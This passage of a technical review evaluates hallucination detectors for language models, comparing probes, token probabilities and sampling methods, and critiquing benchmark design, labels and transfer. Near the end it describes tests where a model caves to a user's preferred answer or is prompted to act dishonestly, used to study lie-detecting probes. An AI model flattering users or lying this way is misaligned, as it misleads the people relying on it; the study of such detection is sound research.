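| Labels | Hundreds to thousands of answers | About 1,000 or more | Often thousands, usable for many writers | Only for the threshold |
| Training | One pass over the answers and a small fit | Hours to days on GPUs | Similar to LoRA at the same size | None |
| Extra operations per answer | 2.5 million | 2 billion | 4.8 trillion at 8 billion weights, plus any source text | 48 trillion, plus comparisons |
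| Access needed | Hidden states | Weights | Text | Repeated answers |
| If the answering model changes | Refit | Retrain | Check the threshold | Check the threshold |
| Errors caught out of 50 | 29–32 | 34–36 | Not tested on LongFact | 14–20 |

Of the methods compared here, repeated sampling takes the most compute to run and catches the fewest errors, but a developer can use it without labels or access to hidden states.

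### What false alarms cost

On long answers, the LoRA probes have about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 details are wrong, a detector at that level catches 35 errors and wrongly flags 95 correct details, so only about 27% of its 130 flags are right.

If a person needs two minutes to check a detail, checking the 130 flagged ones takes more than four hours, or about 7 minutes per error found. Checking all 1,000 would take 33 hours, or 40 minutes per error. Checking only the flagged details is over five times as efficient, but it misses 15 errors.

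False alarms cost much less if a program checks them. At about 60 details per answer, the Claude process costs a little over one cent per detail, so checking the 95 false alarms would cost about a dollar. It is probably better to use a probe to decide what to search for than to show every flag to a reader.

With recall r, false positive rate f and a share π of details wrong, the share of flags that are right is

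rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

At the same recall and false positive rate, 64% of flags are right when a fifth of the details are wrong, 27% when a twentieth are, and 7% when one in a hundred is. A model that makes fewer errors therefore needs a stricter detector. In the example with 50 errors, the false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7% with no loss of recall for half the flags to be right, but raising the threshold normally lowers recall.

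### Setting the threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the costs determine the threshold. When a check costs a and a missed error costs m, an item is worth checking if its probability of being wrong is above a/m. If a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $20, the threshold is 0.05, so most of the flagged items may be correct.

The right threshold on one dataset can be wrong on another for two reasons. One is that errors may be rarer or more common. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data where 35% of answers are wrong, and then moves to a model that gets only 5% wrong. A score of 0.5 used to mean even odds. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the new odds are

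(0.05/0.95) / (0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.098,

which is a probability of about 9%. The ranking hasn't changed, and neither has the AUROC, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags answers that are very probably right.

The scores may also shift because the new text differs in style or subject. A threshold that gave 10% false positives on trivia may give 3% or 30% on medical notes. SAPLMA, for example, needed a much higher threshold for the model's own sentences than for prepared ones.

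The best threshold can differ even between two parts of the same dataset. For the most accurate classifier in the tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the threshold with the highest F1 was 0.65 on the validation data and 0.47 on the test data. The F1 they report on the test data was still within 0.001 of the best possible. But two thresholds with nearly the same F1 can produce very different numbers of false alarms, so a developer who cares about false alarms should measure them directly.

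Setting a threshold accurately takes more labelled answers. With a threshold set on 100 correct items to give a 10% false positive rate, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%, or about 40 to 150 false alarms among 950 correct details. With 1,000 correct items, the range narrows to about 80 to 110 false alarms. Calibration also needs labels. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 graded answers to fit a single number that rescales their detector's scores.

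### Refusing to answer

A system can use a detector to stop the model before it finishes a doubtful answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with LoRA probes trained under a KL penalty. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. The table converts their results into answers per 1,000 questions, and the rest ended in a refusal.

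| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

The system avoided 80% to 87% of the wrong answers but lost 46% to 71% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing errors meaningfully requires losing about half the correct answers, which makes the approach impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. They did not run this test with linear probes, which would probably do somewhat worse.

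Whether it is worth losing some right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. With Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, the system gives up 116 right answers to avoid 454 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But SimpleQA is unusually hard. If the model got 900 of 1,000 easier questions right and the detector stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers, it would give up about 490 right answers to avoid 83 wrong ones. A wrong answer would then have to do about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

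### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

The DRIFT router reads hidden states from one intermediate layer while the model processes the question, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. If the probability is high, the user gets the model's answer. Otherwise, the system sends the question to a slower but more reliable process, such as a larger model or one that searches for evidence.

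Running the detector on the question alone avoids most of the delay of checking a finished answer. The detector runs alongside the model, and Bhatnagar and colleagues say that a question sent elsewhere is delayed by less than the time it takes to generate one token. The detector is somewhat less accurate without the answer. Across three models and four sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.87 from the question alone and 0.76 to 0.94 with the answer included.

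A system can also check for hallucination after generating only part of the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions involving multi-step reasoning, reading only the first 5% of the answer's tokens gave an AUROC 4.9 points lower than reading all of them.

For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Bhatnagar and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy when the model answers every question. Removing the 20% of questions with the lowest scores raises accuracy on the rest to 91.6%, and removing 40% raises it to 95.6%. However, they also list the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, which can't describe the same set of questions. Keeping 60 of every 100 questions at 95.6% accuracy requires 57.4 right answers, but a model with 56.7% accuracy gets only 56.7 of every 100 right.

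If the published curve is accurate, the 20 questions removed from every 100 include about 7.6 that the model would have answered wrongly and 12.4 that it would have answered correctly. A stronger model therefore has to answer more than 62% of them correctly to improve overall accuracy. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per answer, sending it a fifth of the questions brings the average cost to about 2.8 times that of the small model, compared with 10 times for sending it everything. Bhatnagar and colleagues report no test of a stronger model on the questions sent to it, so the gain in accuracy is unknown.

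## How much of the reported accuracy comes from the design of the tests?

Using a detector to decide whether to flag, refuse or reroute an answer relies on it being about as accurate as its published score. The design of the test can make that score too high. The right and wrong answers may differ in wording as well as truth, so a detector can separate them by style. The correctness labels may also be unreliable. A detector can also look impressive because researchers compared it with poorly built alternatives.

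Wording and labels can each add around 0.3 to an AUROC on the worst-affected tests, but the effect is small on others. Supervised probes usually still beat chance, sometimes only slightly, after researchers remove the problem.

### A control that reads no hidden states

*HaluEval* (2023) is a widely used test set that includes questions with a correct answer and a false one that ChatGPT was asked to write. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints a question about which city two New York skyscrapers are in. The false answer is a full 13-word sentence that places them in Albany. The correct answers come from HotpotQA and are usually a few words long, so a detector could do well just by flagging full sentences.

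Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed PARALLAX to measure how much such cues matter. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, then ran a few of the methods on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a control, they scored answers by how closely their wording matched the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. The control uses no hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

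It isn't clear exactly how the control works. The published formula compares each false answer with its reference answer, which gives only one number per pair, so it can't rank the two answers against each other. If the control instead compares every answer with the reference, it uses the correct answer, which a probe normally lacks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both the correct and the false answer, so a probe could make the same comparison. This depends on the prompt, however. Lee and colleagues had the model read one answer at a time.

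PARALLAX also introduced the DRIFT difference probe, which looks at how hidden states change between layers:

1. Average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model.
2. For each of the six pairs of layers, subtract one average from the other. Record the difference, its length, and the cosine of the angle between the two averages.
3. Apply logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the resulting 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers.

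Most of these numbers are redundant. If the four averages are h₁ to h₄, then

h₄ − h₁ = (h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂) + (h₄ − h₃)

so three of the differences determine the other three. A weighted sum of differences is also a weighted sum of the original hidden states. Apart from the 12 lengths and cosines, the DRIFT difference probe can't represent anything that an ordinary linear probe on the same four layers couldn't. The results agree with this. Joining three of the layers end to end, without subtracting, gave an average AUROC of 0.883 on HaluBench across the 12 models, compared with 0.879 for the DRIFT difference probe. On TruthfulQA it was better, at 0.718 against 0.669.

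The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. TruthfulQA tests factual truth, while HaluBench tests whether a supplied text supports the answer.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DRIFT difference probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
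| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average token probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran the HaluEval test with answers that the model generated freely, and the AUROC of the DRIFT difference probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute the drop to the loss of wording cues, but 0.34 is probably an upper estimate of what those cues contributed. The rerun also replaced ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect. The new answers needed new labels, and random errors in those labels would pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

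The evidence from TruthfulQA is weak. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspect a wording artifact whenever a method scores within 0.05 of the control. SAPLMA beats the control by 0.06, but the DRIFT difference probe beats it by 0.04. The DRIFT probe should fail their test, yet they count it as free of artifacts. Its average over the 12 models is 0.669, below the control's 0.69. The case for hidden-state probes in PARALLAX therefore depends mostly on HaluBench, where both probes average about 0.88.

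### Where HaluBench's answers come from

Hussain and Kantarcioglu give HaluBench more weight than HaluEval because, by their description, models wrote HaluBench's answers freely and an automatic judge then labelled them. Ravi and colleagues, who created HaluBench, describe its construction quite differently.

About 10,000 of the roughly 14,900 answers in HaluBench come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four sets of questions about finance, medicine and general reading passages. Half of those 4,000 are the original correct answers. For the other half, GPT-4o was told to make subtle changes that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Only the 900 answers from RAGTruth, about 6% of the total, were written by models in the ordinary way.

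The labels for the 4,000 examples seem good, since human checkers agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 200. But HaluBench mostly consists of supplied answers, which PARALLAX criticises in HaluEval. This similarity may also be why a DRIFT difference probe trained on HaluEval works fairly well on HaluBench.

Wording does affect the scores. In one figure, Hussain and Kantarcioglu put the control at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but their results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. The table is probably right, because they separately report that the DRIFT difference probe, which scores 0.915, beats the control by 0.144, and that puts the control at 0.771. The probes do beat the control, but a score of 0.91 on this test isn't evidence that they would score 0.91 on answers the model wrote itself.

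SAPLMA's scores of 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.91 on HaluBench are also hard to reconcile, because two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample of 500 may have contained few HaluEval answers, or the prompts may have differed.

Several other numbers in PARALLAX conflict:

| Result | Main results table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT difference probe on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
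| DRIFT difference probe on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on deliberately corrupted answers, HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Five label-free methods on HaluBench | 0.31 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.62 |

The confidence intervals don't match the stated design either. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they tested on a held-out fifth of each dataset, which would be about 100 answers for HaluBench. An AUROC of 0.915 on 100 answers should have a margin of about ±0.06, but they report ±0.025, which is what all 500 answers would give. The scores may come from cross-validation over the whole set, which would be reasonable but isn't the method they describe.

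### Why some methods scored near chance

A low score in PARALLAX doesn't always mean that a method fails. EigenScore gives one score per question, so if a test includes each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, its AUROC has to be 0.5. Its AUROC was exactly 0.50 on HaluEval and MedHallu.

The sampling settings may be another problem. According to the paper's technical notes, every answer was generated at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time. Ten samples would then be nearly identical, so methods that measure disagreement between them would not work. The notes may be wrong, though, because a probe that uses the variation between samples scored 0.82 on HaluBench.

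Hussain and Kantarcioglu also rewrote some of the methods themselves. Their version of SAPLMA uses logistic regression instead of a three-layer network. Their description of HaloScope differs even more from the original, because they score an answer by how much of its hidden state lies outside the main directions of variation rather than along them. The original HaloScope scored 0.786 on TruthfulQA with a different model, compared with 0.51 in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also say they reran HaloScope with corrected official code, so we don't know which version produced the 0.51.

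Asking the model directly looks like another weak baseline. In PARALLAX, it had an AUROC of 0.60 on HaluBench. When Ravi and colleagues asked the slightly older Llama-3-70B whether the answers were faithful to the document, it was right 80.1% of the time, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.80 on a balanced test. They gave the model the document and told it to explain its reasoning, which probably helped.

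### Testing SAPLMA on realistic errors

The false statements in SAPLMA's original dataset are often absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues tested whether SAPLMA still works when the false statements are plausible.

Researchers first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same average accuracy, 83% for Llama 2-7b at layer 16. They then built new false sentences from the same tables, choosing wrong values to which the model assigned high probability, and dropped facts that the model didn't seem to know. Accuracy on the new sentences was 74% for classifiers trained on the original sentences and 77% for those trained on the new ones. More plausible false sentences therefore lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, but the classifiers kept most of their advantage over chance.

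For the second test, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b generated ten answers to each TriviaQA question, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. SAPLMA's best average accuracy was 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers had trained on the same kind of answers, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain the drop. Adjusting the threshold didn't help.

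Part of the drop comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, always gets another 40 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right half the time. A detector that separates these three groups, but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the mixed group, has an AUROC of 0.98 over all the answers and 0.5 on the 20 mixed questions alone.

The filter thus removes a cue that is useful in practice, since it helps to know when a question is too hard for the model. SAPLMA does poorly at the harder task that remains, which is judging the answer itself. Newer probes might do better. SAPLMA reads the last token, and Orgad and colleagues got much better results on some tasks by reading the exact answer.

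### When the answer key is unreliable

Many studies label answers automatically by measuring how many words each answer has in common with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The score combines the fraction of the answer's words that are in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words that are in it. Researchers typically count an answer as correct if its score is at least 0.3.

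*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies with a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference is just "1813". One of the answer's 12 words matches, as does the reference's only word, so

ROUGE-L = 2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as right.

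If the reference answer is one word, an n-word answer containing it scores 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 once n is at least 6. The label then depends mostly on whether the answer was short, so any detector that responds to length will seem accurate. The table shows what happened for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from Google searches, when the study replaced these labels with judgments from GPT-4o mini.

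| Detector | AUROC, word-overlap labels | AUROC, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

When answers were labeled by word overlap, answer length was the best detector and semantic entropy the worst. With the better labels from GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy was the best. Mistral got 7.8% of the questions right by word overlap and 39.0% according to GPT-4o mini.

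The study's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, calculated by dividing the fall by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. This is also close to the worst case. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, perplexity fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, although EigenScore fell from 0.816 to 0.686. When the prompt included examples of short answers, perplexity averaged 0.78 for Llama across three datasets with either kind of label.

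Length is partly an artifact, but wrong answers do tend to be longer. A detector has to outperform a word count to be worth its extra computation. With the better labels and short examples in the prompt, the variation in length between Llama's sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as EigenScore (0.747) and slightly below semantic entropy (0.773).

To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 answers, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o mini's much better than they matched those from word overlap. According to the study, the two automatic methods disagreed on these answers. That can't be true of all 200, because each method caught 95.7% of the cases it was looking for, and two methods that always disagree can't both catch the same case. The sample still wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o mini is wrong on ordinary answers.

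Another problem with GPT-4o mini's labels is that the study counts refusals as hallucinations, so a detector gets credit for flagging "I don't have enough information", which isn't a false statement. With short examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open.

*The Illusion of Progress* covers only detectors that need no labels. Supervised probes could be affected more, because a probe trained on word-overlap labels can learn to detect answer length directly. Learned similarity scores seem to have a similar weakness, since TSV and SAPLMA both did worse on TruthfulQA when GPT-4o replaced these scores in judging the answers.

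### Do probes beat the model's own token probabilities?

Token probabilities are free with every answer, so a probe should at least improve on them. Studies disagree about whether it does.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared a linear probe with a confidence score on 500 TriviaQA questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The confidence score was the length-adjusted probability of the answer. It beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for the probe. In the two smaller models, the probe was ahead by 0.03 or less. The largest gap in their results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, but they report it as 0.157 in the abstract.

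| Study and test | Model | Who wrote the answers | Token probabilities | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | The model | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| Obeso and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | The model | 0.938 | 0.918 |
| Obeso and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | The model | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Obeso and colleagues, LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | The model | 0.712 | 0.867 |
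| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.3-70B | The test set | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench | Llama-3.3-70B | Mostly the test set | 0.56 | 0.91 |

(The rows for Obeso and colleagues use the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which did slightly better than perplexity in these tests. The probe in the last two rows is SAPLMA.)

The biggest difference is whether the model wrote the answer itself. When it did, a low probability often means that it was choosing between several possibilities. The probability of a supplied answer partly reflects whether the model would have used those words, so a fluent false sentence can easily be more probable than a terse true one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that models assign high probability to their own mistakes, but the models didn't write most of the mistakes in these tests.

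They also compare a trained probe with an untrained average. A logistic classifier they trained on simple statistics of the token probabilities, such as the minimum and the trend across the answer, scored 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.76 on HaluBench. These scores are far above those of the plain average but no better than those of the wording control.

The probes in Roy and colleagues' study had several disadvantages. They were trained on about 400 answers at a time, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000. They read only the first five positions of each answer, while the confidence score covers the whole answer. Six of the seven models had no instruction training, and such models tend to produce wordy answers. The labels required an exact match with the reference, so a correct but wordy answer counted as wrong. The result is good evidence that a small, quickly built probe can perform worse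 than a confidence score that needs no training, but it is weaker evidence about a well-trained probe.

Even with thousands of training answers, whether a linear probe beats entropy depends on the model. On TriviaQA with a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the errors from Llama-3.1-8B and the probe catches 76%. With Llama-3.3-70B, entropy catches only 55% and the probe catches 86%. The researchers don't explain the reversal. Probes have a clearer advantage on long answers.

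Some published comparisons probably understate how well perplexity detects hallucinations, including the one by Liang and Wang, in which it did worse than chance.

### What a sound test needs

A test that avoids these problems would follow these rules:

1. Have the model under test write the answers. If the detector is meant to check other models' text, use answers that those models wrote in ordinary use, not falsehoods written on request.
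2. Train a text-only classifier on the same answers and labels, without showing it the reference answers, and include answer length among its inputs. Then check whether adding the probe's score improves its predictions. Two detectors can have the same AUROC while catching different errors, so comparing their scores isn't enough.
3. Keep all answers to one question in the same split. Report how well the detector ranks answers to the same question as well as its overall AUROC, to separate judging an answer from recognising a hard question.
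4. Have people check a random sample of the labels, and count refusals separately.
5. Give the baselines a fair chance. This means training a classifier on token probabilities with the same labels as the probe, tuning the penalty on every probe, and reproducing a published result before reporting that someone else's method fails.
6. Shuffle the training labels and retrain, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffle the test labels instead, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5 for any detector, including one that relies entirely on wording.
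7. Use enough test answers. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about ±0.10, which is larger than most of the differences between competing probes.

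## Does a detector work on subjects and formats it was not trained on?

Most of the scores so far come from tests that take the training and test answers from the same dataset. In use, a detector has to work on text that nobody collected in advance. Distribution shift is the difference between a detector's training data and the data it is later used on.

A probe trained on trivia answers may learn to treat a rare name as a sign of error, because models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones. If 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones contain a rare name, a detector that uses only this cue has an AUROC of 0.80. In summaries of court judgments, however, nearly every sentence names some unknown claimant or witness. If 90% of both right and wrong sentences contain a rare name, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.50.

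The AUROC can also fall below chance. The errors in a legal summary may be in sentences like "the court dismissed the appeal", which contain no names. If 30% of the wrong sentences and 70% of the right ones contain a rare name, a detector that flags rare names has an AUROC of 0.30. Testing it on trivia would not reveal this problem, because rare names do predict errors there.

### Tests in which detectors fail

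*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) reports a cue of this kind in RAGTruth, a dataset whose labels mark text that the source doesn't support. RAGTruth has three tasks, and the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that contain a hallucination is 86% for turning structured data into prose, 52% for answering questions and 46% for summarizing. The structured data comes in JSON, and a linear probe detected JSON in the prompt from one hidden state with an AUROC of 1.0.

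A rule that flags every response to the JSON task and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712. The published score for SAPLMA on the same responses is 0.704. ReDeEP, a more elaborate method that measures how much the model relies on the source and how much on its own stored knowledge, has published scores of 0.733 to 0.746.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. One detector uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

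| Detector for Llama-2-7B | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

Some researchers conclude that simple and advanced detection methods both perform close to chance outside their training data, and report the same result for detectors trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth.

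Some of these numbers may exaggerate the failure. For logistic regression and the random forest, the published AUROC nearly always equals the recall averaged over the two classes, which happens when someone computes AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three right ones 0.6 each. It ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so its true AUROC is 1.0. But with a threshold of 0.5 it flags all six, and the AUROC of those decisions is 0.5. Logistic regression seems to have done something similar on SQuAD, because its average F1 of 0.33 is what a detector gets on a balanced test by giving every answer the same label. It may still have ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, in which case a new threshold would have restored its accuracy.

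The SAPLMA result is stronger evidence. SAPLMA also flagged every SQuAD answer, but identical decisions would give exactly 0.5, so its 0.552 must have been computed from its scores, which therefore ranked the answers poorly.

The tests between RAGTruth's own tasks are also hard to interpret, because logistic regression averaged only 0.576 on the task it was trained on. Its score had little room to fall on the other tasks, where it averaged 0.515. Both averages come from the layer that worked best on all the tasks together. With better-chosen layers, the same-task scores were 0.64 to 0.69. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe, which had a larger training set, averaged 0.859 over the same three tasks, so these experiments are better evidence about weak probes than about strong ones.

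Even a method with few trained parts can depend on the data used to tune it. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, ReDeEP scored 0.622 for Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the settings tuned on Dolly lowered its score by only 0.03.

### The PARALLAX transfer table

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the DRIFT difference probe on each of their six datasets and tested it on all six, using Llama-3.3-70B. When the training and test datasets differed, the 30 scores averaged 0.504, and 21 of them were between 0.45 and 0.55.

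But three of the six probes also failed on their own datasets, scoring 0.40 on the medical set MedHallu, 0.48 on the legal questions and 0.44 on RAGTruth. Because these probes never learned to detect errors, they can't show whether that ability transfers. The table below includes only the other three datasets.

| Training data | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
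| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.602 | 0.725 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.804 |
| Same dataset, from the main results | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The bottom row should match the diagonal, since both show scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. But its scores are 0.11 to 0.32 higher, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain why. The transfer experiment may have used a weaker version of the probe, and a stronger one might have transferred better.

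On TruthfulQA, the probes trained on other datasets did as well as the one trained on TruthfulQA, but none did well. The best transfer score was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench. This is weaker evidence of transfer because HaluBench is mostly made from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as transfer within one kind of test, even though they classify HaluEval's answers as supplied and HaluBench's as freely generated.

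The three failed probes scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance. They presumably learned some property of the text that correlates with errors in one dataset and with correct answers in the other, like the rare names in the legal summaries.

### Tests in which detectors transfer

Detectors do much better when the new questions resemble the training questions. A TSV that Park and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA scored 0.798, only 0.042 below one trained on TriviaQA. It also beat two methods that were not transferred from another dataset, perplexity (0.763) and HaloScope, which was trained on TriviaQA answers (0.762).

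Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the DRIFT router's detector on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, using Qwen-2.5-7B. They fixed the layer in advance, since choosing the best layer for each new set would have required labels from that set. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. In their main experiments, which trained and tested on the same set and used the best layer for each, AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 from the question alone and from 0.87 to 0.94 with the answer. AUROC therefore fell very little in the easiest transfers, but probably by 0.10 or more in the hardest.

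They conclude that developers can train one detector and use it on diverse questions without retraining, but this goes further than the evidence. Three of the four sets contain short factual questions, and the fourth is multiple-choice. In all four, the model answers from memory rather than from a document, and none involves a long answer.

Han and colleagues' claim probes also worked fairly well when trained on biographies and tested on varied topics, and vice versa. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers transferred well to short ones, but those trained on short answers did not transfer well to long ones.

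In contrast, Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe was close to chance whenever they left trivia, medical exams or school mathematics out of its training data. The large change in subject might explain the failure on mathematics, but the DRIFT router's tests also included trivia and exam questions, and transfer mostly worked there. The studies used different models, and the router's detectors are much larger than a linear probe, but we don't know which difference matters.

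### Other languages

In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested their detector, MultiHaluDet, in four languages. It computes summary statistics of the hidden states at 32 layers, processes them with a small transformer, and combines the votes of six classifiers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English test sets and checked 100 translated examples per language in each set. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B.

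| Language | HaluEval, MultiHaluDet | HaluEval, best other method | TriviaQA, MultiHaluDet | TriviaQA, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

The scores are lower for languages that are rarer in the model's training text, as one would expect if the model processes those languages less accurately. Llama-2-7B shows the same pattern.

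This may not be transfer between languages. Alvi and colleagues say they did no language-specific fine-tuning, but not whether they trained the detector on English alone. They also say they combined the four languages into one collection. If they split that collection at random, the training data could include the French version of a question that the detector is later tested on in Bangla.

The tests may also be too easy. Each TriviaQA question appears once with its reference answer and once with a wrong answer written by Gemma-2-2B, a small model. Reference answers are usually a few words long and models tend to write more, so length alone may separate many of the pairs, even after translation. The methods that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested did much worse on claims that people wrote in other languages.

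### General and specific truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for why some probes transfer to new kinds of statements and others don't. They suggest that a model's hidden states have many directions along which true and false statements differ. Some directions separate true from false on almost any subject, some work for only one kind of statement, and the rest are in between. Training a probe on one kind of statement yields a mixture of these directions, and how well the probe transfers depends on how much of the mixture is general.

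They built a dataset with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Gemini 3 Pro wrote true and false versions of four of the five kinds of statement, about 1,200 statements per kind. The 4,000 examples of the fifth kind, ethical statements, came from an existing dataset. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each kind on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

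Two more tests involve lying. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a science or mathematics question on its own, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie.

The expectation-inverted test prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and uses true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. Because true statements break that instruction, Ying and colleagues label them as lies and the false statements as honest.

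Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both tests. The inverted test reverses the labels, so a probe that still followed factual truth would score close to 0, and one that followed the instruction would score close to 1. The probes did neither, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to stop them from separating simple true statements from false ones. This is probably a concern for anyone who runs a detector on a system that plays characters.

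In the other direction, a probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Reversing its scores gives 0.72, so it had learned something about factual truth, but with the sign flipped.

### Can anyone predict which transfers will work?

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly by comparing two probes' weights, w_A for the training domain and w_B for the test domain:

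similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

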